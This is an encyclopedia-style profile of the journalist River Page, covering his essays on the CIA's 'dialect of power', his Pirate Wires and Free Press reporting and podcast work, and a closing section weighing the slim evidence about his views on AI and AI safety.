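# River Page: journalist at Pirate Wires and The Free Press

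## Essays on politics and culture, 2021–2022

River Page is an American journalist who writes about politics and culture. He began by writing essays, chiefly for American Affairs, a quarterly of policy and political thought, and the online magazine Compact. He then became a staff writer at Pirate Wires, Mike Solana's media company and newsletter on technology, politics and culture, and later a reporter at The Free Press, Bari Weiss's news and opinion outlet. His author page at The Free Press also lists the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, as having published his work.

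Page's author notes from 2021 and 2022 were brief. American Affairs described him as "a writer living in the Florida Panhandle". Compact's author page uses the same words and also mentions the Washington Examiner and his Substack blog. Neither note lists an employer or a university. From his first long essay on, he wrote about the professional class, the university-educated people who run the media, the civil service and large companies.

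### The CIA and the new dialect of power

That first long essay began with a CIA advertisement. In January 2021 the agency relaunched its public image to attract younger and more diverse applicants, and that spring its "Humans of CIA" recruitment videos spread online. In the most notorious one, an officer calls herself "a cisgender millennial who has been diagnosed with generalized anxiety disorder", says she is "intersectional", and refuses to internalise "misguided, patriarchal ideas" of what a woman should be. Hardly anyone liked it. In *The Intersectional CIA?*, the journalist Jeet Heer counted a few approving liberals, a good deal of disgust on the left, and complaints on the right about a "woke" CIA ("woke" being by then a mostly hostile word for the politics of identity and social justice). The economist Tyler Cowen was cheerful about it, reasoning in Marginal Revolution's *Should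 the CIA be putting out “Woke” ads?* (2021) that nothing would make wokeness uncool faster than the agency's endorsement.

In *The CIA and the New Dialect of Power* (American Affairs, Winter 2021), Page argues that the CIA was speaking its own language, not borrowing somebody else's as most of these critics assumed. He defines this dialect as "radical New Left politics internalized, individualized, and regurgitated by the professional class", referring to the student and anti-war radicals of the 1960s. He compares it with the transatlantic accent of an older elite, the half-English speech of Franklin Roosevelt and Katharine Hepburn. British-style boarding schools, which many of the CIA's first recruits attended, taught that accent, as universities now teach the new dialect. Page argues that both ways of talking are useful because most people don't talk like that. On his account, the public's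 distaste for the advertisement didn't matter much because the CIA was not addressing the public.

He adds that the rebranding was apparently working, and quotes a spokesman who called 2020 "a standout recruitment year" and the 2021 intake the third-largest in a decade. Those figures can't show that, because the 2020 recruits signed up before the relaunch.

Much of the essay relies on comparing the dialect to an accent, but the comparison is imperfect because words make claims and accents don't. A speaker who calls something "patriarchal" is claiming that men hold power over women in some respect, and that claim is true or false whoever makes it. Page mostly treats the dialect as a manner of speaking. He later takes up the view of Ed West, an editor at the British site UnHerd, that wokeness is a Western vernacular with no ideology or programme behind it. If West is right, it makes sense to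 ask what the language is for and leave aside whether it is correct, but a reader on the left would object to that step.

Page makes two claims about the CIA and the dialect, and they need different evidence. The first is that intelligence officers and left-wing journalists now belong to the same class. The second is that the agency had "some hand in creating the New Left intelligentsia" from which the dialect came.

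Page's evidence for the shared class consists mostly of portraits. He reads two memoirs by former officers, Tracy Walder's *The Unexpected Spy* and Amaryllis Fox's *Life Undercover*. Both women were professors' daughters. Fox went from a private school in Washington to Oxford and then to Georgetown, where the CIA's agent in residence recruited her at twenty-two. Page is interested in the books' form. Both are stories of personal growth in the manner of a college admissions essay, which he takes to be the model for nearly all professional-class prose. The observation is sharp, but it is based on two people who chose to publish memoirs, and it's unclear how far it applies to their colleagues.

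Page also cites a 2017 poll in which Democrats viewed the CIA more positively than Republicans did, for the first time since pollsters began asking in 2003. In 2018 two former CIA officers, Abigail Spanberger and Elissa Slotkin, won House seats as Democrats with the help of well-off suburbs that had turned against Donald Trump. Valerie Plame, whose cover as a CIA officer the Bush administration had blown, raised many small donations when she ran for the House in a much poorer New Mexico district, but she won only 24.8 percent of the primary vote. This is decent evidence that educated liberals had grown fond of the agency, but it is less clear that class explains why. Trump was attacking the intelligence services at the time, and Page himself says this reinforced liberals' trust in them.

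Page's case for the dialect's descent is weaker. Page begins with the Congress for Cultural Freedom, through which the CIA funded art and literature on the non-communist left after the Second World War. Page then turns to the feminist Gloria Steinem, who worked with the agency through a front organisation and led a group sent to disrupt a Marxist youth festival in Vienna in 1959. According to Page, the CIA's flirtation with the New Left became untenable when parts of the movement took up arms. Many of the radicals retreated into the universities, where they cultivated the "radical liberalism" that became the dialect.

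Told in that order, the story has a gap, because the people who created the dialect are the ones the agency had just broken with. Page tries to fill it with area studies, a pet project of William Donovan, who ran the CIA's wartime predecessor. But area studies is the study of foreign regions, which has little to do with words like "cisgender". The Steinem passages are also careless. Page writes in one passage that she "freely admitted" her CIA work and in another that she kept it secret. Both may be true of different years, but he doesn't say which. He also says the Democratic Socialists of America condemned her in 2018, after it had abolished the honorary chair she held, but his own footnote dates the statement to February 2016.

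Page's most ambitious link is between the CIA and queer theory, the academic field that treats sexual and gender categories as products of society. He writes that an internal CIA report "expressed great hope" in France's New Philosophers, and that their ideas, "particularly Michel Foucault's", helped to found the field. His only reference is the report itself, *France* (1985), subtitled "Defection of the Leftist Intellectuals", which doesn't support his claim.

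The New Philosophers whom the CIA's analysts describe are Bernard-Henri Lévy, André Glucksmann and their circle, mostly former Communists who left the party after the upheavals of May 1968 and wrote best-sellers against Marxism and the Soviet Union. Time's *A coterie of young writers attacks Marxism as evil* had introduced them to Americans in much the same terms. The analysts discuss Foucault separately, calling him an "anthropologist" who turned down a post under President Mitterrand. They place him beside Claude Lévi-Strauss in the structuralist school, which they credit with helping to demolish Marxist influence in the social sciences. They discuss him because of Marxism, not sexuality or gender. "Great hope" also overstates the analysts' view, because although they were pleased that anti-Americanism had gone out of fashion in Paris, they judged that the New Philosophers' influence was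 waning and that they "no longer seem to have anything new to say".

Others had treated this paper as important before Page did. Gabriel Rockhill, in an essay excerpted by Foucault News (2017), presented it as the CIA's study of the French theory associated with Foucault, Jacques Lacan and Roland Barthes, although the analysts themselves put Lacan and Barthes among the last "Communist savants". CounterPunch's *Why the CIA Cares About Marxism* (2017), a reply to Rockhill, argued that the failings of the Communist organisations did most to turn left-wing academics towards such theory, and that the CIA's own people knew it. On that reading, the agency was observing a change that others had caused, whereas Page's argument requires the agency to have helped cause it.

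Page also claims that the CIA's position on homosexuality "has always been liberal for its time". As evidence, he says that James Angleton, its counterintelligence chief from 1954 to 1974, hired a man whom the State Department had fired for propositioning an Army officer, and befriended Guy Burgess, an openly gay British diplomat later exposed as a Soviet spy. These examples show how one official behaved, not what the agency's policy was. In 1982 the CIA dismissed a technician who had told a security officer that he was gay, and it defended the decision up to the Supreme Court in *Webster v. Doe*.

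The claim about class still stands, because two groups can end up talking alike from having gone to the same universities, regardless of what the CIA was doing in Vienna in 1959.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned theories

Page also writes about how the professional class decides what to believe. He divides conspiracy theories into "sanctioned" and "unsanctioned". A sanctioned theory has the backing of mainstream institutions such as the FBI and the CIA, and is expressed in legal and technical words such as "dossier", "asset" and "collusion". An unsanctioned theory lacks that backing and is expressed in words like "cabal", "patsy" and "false flag", which Page calls the swear words of the new dialect. His main example of a sanctioned theory is the belief that Trump colluded with Russia to interfere in the 2016 election. He discussed the distinction again on the podcast After the ‘End of History’.

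The best passage is about Operation Northwoods, a Cold War proposal by American officials to stage attacks on Americans and so justify a war with Cuba. Page describes it in the forbidden vocabulary, with an "elite cabal" and "deep-state officials", and only then mentions that it is a documented historical fact. By then the reader has felt the effect of those words. The scheme is less convincing as a classification. Page puts the official account of John F. Kennedy's assassination alongside the collusion theory, but under that account Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, so there was no conspiracy. Page has really identified institutional endorsement, which true accounts can have as easily as false ones, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

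### Lennard on the left, Ahmari on the right

Page names Natasha Lennard, who wrote about the advertisement in The Intercept (2021), as someone who insisted that the CIA had co-opted the language. Lennard did think so, but she took it as her premise and argued against people on her own side who had concluded that an idea the CIA could pick up so easily must be hollow. She replied that co-optation doesn't show whether an idea is useful, pointing out that institutions have made Martin Luther King a harmless icon and that fascists have used the language of working-class solidarity. The second example is awkward for anyone who, like Page, would rather talk about class than identity.

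Page responds that leftists have to call it co-optation because otherwise they would have to admit that their "revolutionary" language justifies their place in the elite, just as it does for the CIA. No leftist could rebut this claim about their motives, because Page counts the embarrassment as evidence. The response also misses Lennard's point, since if a concept's worth doesn't depend on who borrowed it, it doesn't depend on who had it first either.

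Evidence about effects would count more against her, and Page offers a little. He mentions the fall in black wealth under Barack Obama. He also mentions Aung San Suu Kyi, who spoke movingly about Myanmar's minorities in an interview with the young Amaryllis Fox but failed to stop the persecution of the Rohingya once she was in power. He observes that the left has won nearly every culture war of the past seventy years while inequality grew and unions shrank. These trends did coincide, but that doesn't show that the victories were empty for the people who won them, and they might matter to a gay officer at today's CIA.

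Page disagrees with Sohrab Ahmari, a writer on the right, who had imagined eco-terrorists in nuclear plants catching a President Kamala Harris off guard because her spies "spend their days analysing their identities". Page objects that the story assumes the CIA used to be good at its job, and he lists its failures, from the Bay of Pigs through the Iranian Revolution and 9/11 to the collapse of the Afghan government in 2021. He also points to Ahmari's joke that the Guantanamo base will be named after Mumia Abu-Jamal, a cause célèbre of the left, while its mission will have hardly changed. Page concludes that even the fiercest critics of wokeness suspect that it can change "appearances, not purposes".

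Page then quotes with approval Ahmari's claim that wokeness serves the ruling elite by hiding economic injustice from workers behind an impression of furious change. He omits the second function Ahmari described, which worried Ahmari more, of keeping uncomfortable facts from the elite itself. Ahmari's example was the origin of Covid-19, where he thought the fear of sounding xenophobic had stopped people from asking about a laboratory leak. The omission matters because an institution that bad news can't reach will act differently even if its purposes stay the same. Page's own account of unsanctioned theories, which people learn to dismiss by their vocabulary, describes something very like Ahmari's second function, but he doesn't connect the two.

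### Compact and the newsletter

Ahmari co-founded the magazine Compact in March 2022. Despite the disagreement, it published Page's essays "Fake Gay History" on 8 April and "How Democrats Became the Anti-Charisma Party" on 19 July.

The July essay extends the discussion of the dialect from the CIA to elections. Page writes that Obama won over crowds in 2008 by how he spoke, since what he said was a string of platitudes, and that he was the last charismatic politician the Democrats produced. Page gives two reasons why none followed. Democratic politicians had adopted the new dialect of power, whose gender-neutral terms and endless qualifications "make charisma impossible", and progressives had come to regard charisma itself as a sexist and racist idea.

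Page supports this with a short history of the word "charisma." Following the media scholar John Potts, he traces it to Saint Paul, who turned the Greek *charis*, or grace, into a term for supernatural gifts. The best known is the gift of tongues, which let the first Christians address foreigners at Pentecost in the listeners' languages. The sociologist Max Weber later gave charisma its secular meaning, a kind of authority that comes from the person. Page thinks Democrats lack charisma in both senses, because they avoid ordinary language and lose authority as a result.

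This fits with the American Affairs essay. A way of talking that sets the speaker apart from most people helps in a CIA job interview but hurts with voters, as Plame's defeat in New Mexico had already suggested. It is less clear how many votes it loses, since Joe Biden, who was not known as a captivating speaker, had beaten Trump less than two years before.

Page's newsletter, Chain Smoking to Babylon, covered a wider range of subjects. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists 36 issues under the tagline "An extended tour of the American mind". Late in 2022 he wrote about the Canadian law that extended assisted dying beyond the terminally ill, and about the murder of five people at a gay bar in Colorado Springs. Another post was a conversation about the year's events that digressed to Oprah Winfrey and female cult leaders. Gay life and politics recur across the magazine essays and the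 newsletter. In both of the long political essays, he listens to how people in authority talk before asking what they want. In his farewell to subscribers, Page said he would be concentrating on other writing projects and didn't want to charge them for posts he probably wouldn't write.

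## Pirate Wires and the move to The Free Press, 2023–2026

By April 2023 Page was writing for Pirate Wires. Mike Solana founded it in 2020 as a newsletter and podcast and later hired editors and writers. He was still editor-in-chief when he appeared on Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* (2025). He is also chief marketing officer of Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and both the firm and Thiel put money into the newsletter. According to the encyclopedia article *Pirate Wires*, Christopher Beam of The Atlantic speculated in October 2024 that Silicon Valley money might have too much influence on the publication, and Solana maintained that the company was fully independent. That doesn't quite address the concern, since an editor who also does marketing for a venture capital firm knows what suits it without being told. The tie probably matters less for Page than for his colleagues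 who cover technology, because he wrote so much about towns, politicians and unusual things on the internet.

The dates of Page's time at Pirate Wires come mostly from podcast show notes, many of them gathered in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of river page*. His earliest firmly dated article is from 23 April 2023. He appeared on the first episode of the Pirate Wires podcast on 16 June, and by August the show notes listed him as staff. Blocked and Reported, a podcast about internet controversies, introduced him as a "staff writer" in March 2024. He probably left that spring. His last credit on the Pirate Wires podcast is from 19 April, and he is absent from *Alito's False Flag, Vivek's Buzzfeed Makeover, Infrastructure Bill Fail*, an episode recorded hours before the verdict in Donald Trump's New York trial on 30 May. On 25 July The Free Press's podcast, Honestly, introduced him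 as one of the outlet's writers.

### The methamphetamine forum

The April 2023 article, *The Strange and Fascinating World of r/meth*, was about a Reddit forum that had 144,000 members at the time. In his introduction, Solana mentions a moderator, himself an addict, who tries to warn people off methamphetamine. But he mostly describes a place where addicts talk about the drug, from practical advice to long discussions of the "shadow people", dark figures that heavy users see, usually after days without sleep.

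Page wrote the article as a guided tour and included himself in it. Besides reading the forum, he had a source, a drug user who emailed him. In a passage that RealClearBooks (2023) carried the next day, he calls the source "bright and empathetic" and is amused by their precautions. The source had used a pet photographer's name on Reddit, but then wrote to Page, a journalist they didn't know, from an ordinary email account. Page also compares the moderation team's stability to that of an Italian government.

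Page's most interesting remark in that passage is that self-pity, which he calls "the driving force of the internet since the 2010s", is hard to find on r/meth. Most people would expect a forum for addicts to be full of it. The remark fits with what he had been saying for a while. In 2021 he discussed the left and "therapeutic culture", among other things, on the literary podcast Getting Lit. He seems to have liked r/meth partly because its users pitied themselves less than people elsewhere online with much smaller problems.

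It is hard to know how far to trust the observation. A visitor can notice that a tone is missing but can't easily tell how rare it is, or whether it is any rarer than on unrelated forums. Gavin Brookes, a linguist at Lancaster University, used a method better suited to that kind of question in a 2023 study of how methamphetamine users present themselves. He and his co-authors analysed 1,000 threads, totalling 318,422 words, from a subreddit for regular users of crystal meth. The tone may also depend on who posts. A forum for people who take the drug will mostly attract those who are still taking it and are well enough to post, and people who bitterly regret it may have gone to a recovery forum instead.

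The podcast Blocked and Reported still linked to the article eleven months after its publication, when Page came on to discuss Ayesha Erotica, an underground pop singer whose fans would not let her leave public life.

### Reports from Hamtramck, Florida and elsewhere

Page's other work for Pirate Wires often covered local government. In autumn 2023 he reported on Hamtramck, a small city next to Detroit where a Muslim city council had fallen out with progressives over the Pride flag. The podcast's producers billed the story as a Muslim mayor banning the flag, which is a little misleading because the council voted for the ban and it also covered other flags. Michigan Public's *Hamtramck can ban LGBTQ+ pride flags on public property, judge says* (2025) explains that the council allowed only five flags on public flagpoles, among them the American flag, the Michigan flag and flags representing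 the "international character" of residents. The city had flown a Pride flag in June 2021 and June 2022, before some council members objected that it clashed with the beliefs of some Muslims.

The story suited Page, who had spent years arguing that the language of identity hides conflicts of interest. In Hamtramck, two groups that progressives usually defend together were in conflict over the Pride flag. Axios' *Hamtramck Pride flag ban stokes tensions* (2023) describes a rally against the ban that drew more than a hundred people near City Hall that June. Its organiser, Amanda Levitt, wanted to remind the city that gay and transgender people had a long history there. Opponents also sued, and in September 2025 federal judge David Lawson dismissed the case, finding that the ban did not violate the Constitution. The ruling settles what the council may do, but not whether it treated its gay residents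 fairly or whether progressives had been naive about their allies.

On 27 September 2023 Pirate Wires published Page's report on Brightline, the private railway that had connected Miami to Orlando a few days earlier. On the podcast that week he argued that Florida could build high-speed rail and California couldn't. Solana made the broader argument in his introduction, writing that California was "a crippling ideology as much as a state" and that Florida was the exception to a national inability to build.

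The best evidence for the comparison is that passengers can ride the Florida train, but it is debatable whether that train is high-speed rail. In *What Republicans Don't Want You to Know About Private High-Speed Rail*, a later article that wasn't addressed to Page, The New Republic gives the Florida line's top speed as 125 miles per hour. It says America's first high-speed railway would be Brightline West, a separate project designed for 200 miles per hour, if the company completes it as planned. The Florida line also runs for much of its length beside an existing freight line over flat land, while California is trying to build a new and much faster railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Florida's success shows that a modest project can get finished, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if Florida attempted a project like California's.

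In the December 2023 podcast "Abolish Kwanzaa", Page discussed how Maulana Karenga, a black nationalist activist, devised Kwanzaa in 1966, and asked why anyone still celebrates it. The show notes call it a "fake holiday". The same objection would apply to every holiday, since somebody invented them all, and Mother's Day is only about half a century older. A case for abolition would need evidence that Kwanzaa does some harm, or that more institutions promote it than families celebrate it.

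Two of his 2024 pieces were closer to conventional reporting. In February he wrote "America's Mayor", about Tiffany Henyard, mayor of the Chicago suburb of Dolton. The headline was a title the press once gave Rudy Giuliani. Henyard was by then notorious for her spending and her feuds with the village's trustees, and she lost the Democratic primary a year later. In April he wrote about a San Francisco organisation that helped people find places to squat. He also covered Florida's bill to ban lab-grown meat and the policies attached to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. In June 2023 he went to Trump's arraignment in Miami and described the supporters outside as a "boomer tailgate army".

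Some of these subjects are ones a conservative audience enjoys being angry about, and the headlines are written to appeal to that anger. But the choice of places is partly Page's own. He often writes about Florida, where he was living when he wrote for American Affairs, and about small governments that few national reporters cover.

### The podcast

The Pirate Wires podcast came out weekly, usually on a Friday, and ran for about an hour. Solana led a conversation about the week's news with his writers, who also took turns explaining their own articles. Page, for example, presented one on Hamtramck, and Sanjana Friedman presented one on a scandal in San Francisco. The usual panel was Solana, Page, Friedman and Brandon Gorrell, though guests sometimes joined or replaced them. In July 2023, Liz Wolfe of the libertarian magazine Reason joined just Solana and Page for an episode about Robert F.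 Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign.

Page appears in the credits of thirty episodes between 16 June 2023 and 19 April 2024, including every Friday episode in the first sixteen weeks of 2024. He is listed as "featuring", like everyone else on the panel, including Solana. "Co-host" fairly describes his role, although Solana was plainly in charge and the show mostly followed Solana's interests.

The podcast is a difficult source for Page's own views because its titles and summaries were written to provoke and cover the whole panel. One December 2023 episode is called "Everyone Is Racist". When Miles Klee criticised Pirate Wires in Rolling Stone, the four regulars spent the first twenty minutes of the 1 March 2024 episode on what they called "our first hit piece". A summary like that is not enough to attribute the group's opinion to any one of them.

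The show continued without him. Friedman, Solana and two guests were the panel on *Trump Coin Chaos, Fake Right Wing Vibe Shift In Tech?* in June 2024. In August, Solana started "Pirate Idol", an on-air contest to find a new regular contributor. By October, the credits on Pirate Wires mostly listed Solana, Gorrell and Riley Nork.

### The Free Press

Page's title at The Free Press is reporter, though much of what he has published there is commentary. In his first weeks he argued that Twitter, by then officially X, was now the centre of American politics "for better or worse", and that the old saying "Twitter isn't real life" had never seemed less true. Joe Biden had announced his withdrawal from the presidential race in a letter posted there on 21 July 2024, and had endorsed Kamala Harris shortly afterwards. The singer Charli XCX had then declared that Harris "IS brat", after the title of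 her own new album, and the Harris campaign had recoloured its account to match the cover. Brian Schatz, a senator from Hawaii, had endorsed Harris with a photo of himself climbing a coconut tree, a reference to a viral Harris quotation.

Two years earlier, Page had argued that Democrats could no longer produce a charismatic politician, and for a few weeks Harris looked like a counterexample. He discussed the article with Kat Rosenfield on the podcast Honestly, where the host asked whether any of this would turn into votes. Harris lost in November. Page's claim is consistent with that result if he meant that politicians and journalists now conduct their business on Twitter. It looks much weaker as a claim about voters, most of whom were not on Twitter.

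His best-documented article of 2025, "The Online Right Is Building a Monster", published on 19 February, is about right-wing trolls who make antisemitic and misogynist memes, partly to infuriate liberals. Meghan Daum, who interviewed him about it on The Unspeakable Podcast, had assumed that most of them were bots or teenagers, but Page told her that many were grown men. Their age matters to the argument because an adult who has spent years making a joke that a teenager might outgrow is more likely to mean it, or to have come to mean it.

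In the same interview, Page suggested that economic inequality helps to explain why young men have become so preoccupied with their looks. A man who doesn't expect to afford a house or a middle-class family life can at least control his own body. Daum's summary presents this as an alternative to blaming Instagram and TikTok. The idea is attractive and returns to the class explanations of Page's early essays, but the two causes are difficult to separate because the same generation has had both expensive housing and smartphones. It would help to know whether young men with good prospects are any less vain, but Page doesn't seem to have offered evidence on that.

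The article led to appearances on several other programmes. On 25 February he discussed the toxicity of X on Rising, a daily political show. On 15 March he spent more than two and a half hours on Break the Rules with Dave Greene, a YouTube commentator who calls himself The Distributist, debating whether the right's excesses would ruin its good ideas. A week later he appeared on the Comedy Cellar's podcast, in an episode titled "The Far Right is in for Major Backlash". He had made his name by criticising the left's language, and was now complaining about the right's to many of the same listeners.

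In early June 2025, he discussed another article, "How the Democrats Lost Men Like Me", on Chicago's Morning Answer, a conservative radio show. The title implies that he once supported the party. He may have voted for it, but he was criticizing the left before he worked for either Pirate Wires or The Free Press. In September 2020 the podcast I'm So Popular introduced him as a "Marxist writer", and by early 2021 he was attacking the Democratic Socialists of America in an essay called "The Standpoint Bureaucracy".

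That essay appeared in Twink Revolution, a small left-wing gay publication where Page was a contributing editor in 2021. His Free Press biography is fuller than the old American Affairs note and names his other outlets, but it omits Twink Revolution. A reader who knew him only from the Free Press biography would think he had always worked on or near the political right. The biography also describes his work at Pirate Wires as "covering technology, politics, and culture", which is nearly that publication's slogan and gives little idea of the squatters, mayors and methamphetamine users he wrote about.

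Paramount, the parent company of CBS, bought The Free Press in October 2025. Page's most recent appearance listed on ivy.fm is the Chicago interview of 5 June 2025, four months before the sale. His author page lists him as a reporter at The Free Press, but the page is undated, so it is not good evidence that he still worked there in 2026.

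## Writing and remarks on AI

There is very little evidence of what Page thinks about AI. His author pages at American Affairs and Compact list three essays in total, and none appears to be about AI. His biography at The Free Press doesn't name any articles. He may well have written about AI for Pirate Wires or The Free Press, but without a dated article or remark, any account of his views would be guesswork.

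Pirate Wires covered AI, often mockingly, but Page's having worked there is weak evidence of his own views on it. In November 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. A 2023 Pirate Wires article on OpenAI included the line "it is not enough to be non-decel, we must be anti-decel". A "decel", or decelerationist, wants to slow technology down, and the line parodies a well-known anti-racist slogan. Page had been writing about that kind of language since 2021, but nothing connects him with the line.

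The same goes for an article of 22 February 2024 about Google's AI model, Gemini, in which Pirate Wires (2024) joked that the company's image generator had "erased white people from human history". Page was on the podcast panel the next day, as he was every Friday that winter, and may have discussed Gemini. He had left by the time Solana interviewed Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, partly about AI. The interview came out in September 2024, and the *Pirate Wires* episode list names only Solana and Tan as speakers.

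Page could easily have worked at Pirate Wires without writing much about AI. Solana describes a company with separate newsletters for the technology business, optimistic science and technology stories, and San Francisco politics, and a flagship that ran features and "notes from the nation". Page's reports on Hamtramck and Dolton seem to fit the flagship. If colleagues handled the technology newsletters, they would have done most of the writing about AI, but this is inferred from Page's subjects, and how the work was actually divided is not known.

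Page's coverage of the CHIPS Act is the closest he is known to have come to writing about the politics of AI. AI companies need advanced chips, but the law's subsidies don't regulate how anyone uses them. He has also written about a drug forum and right-wing trolls, so AI in everyday culture would seem to suit him better, but those pieces are about how people behave online, not how they use chatbots or AI companions.

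Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, might also have interested him. It supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, the research and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that most of the new AI policy groups there had links to the movement. Open Philanthropy, a large funder financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models.

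Critics of this work often call the people who do it "AI doomers", a usually dismissive label for those who think advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Page's essay on the CIA could support opposite conclusions about his view of the debate over AI risk. He might regard talk of catastrophic risk as another professional-class dialect, useful for getting a job at a think tank. Or he might think "doomer", like "cabal" and "false flag", lets people dismiss a claim without looking at the evidence.
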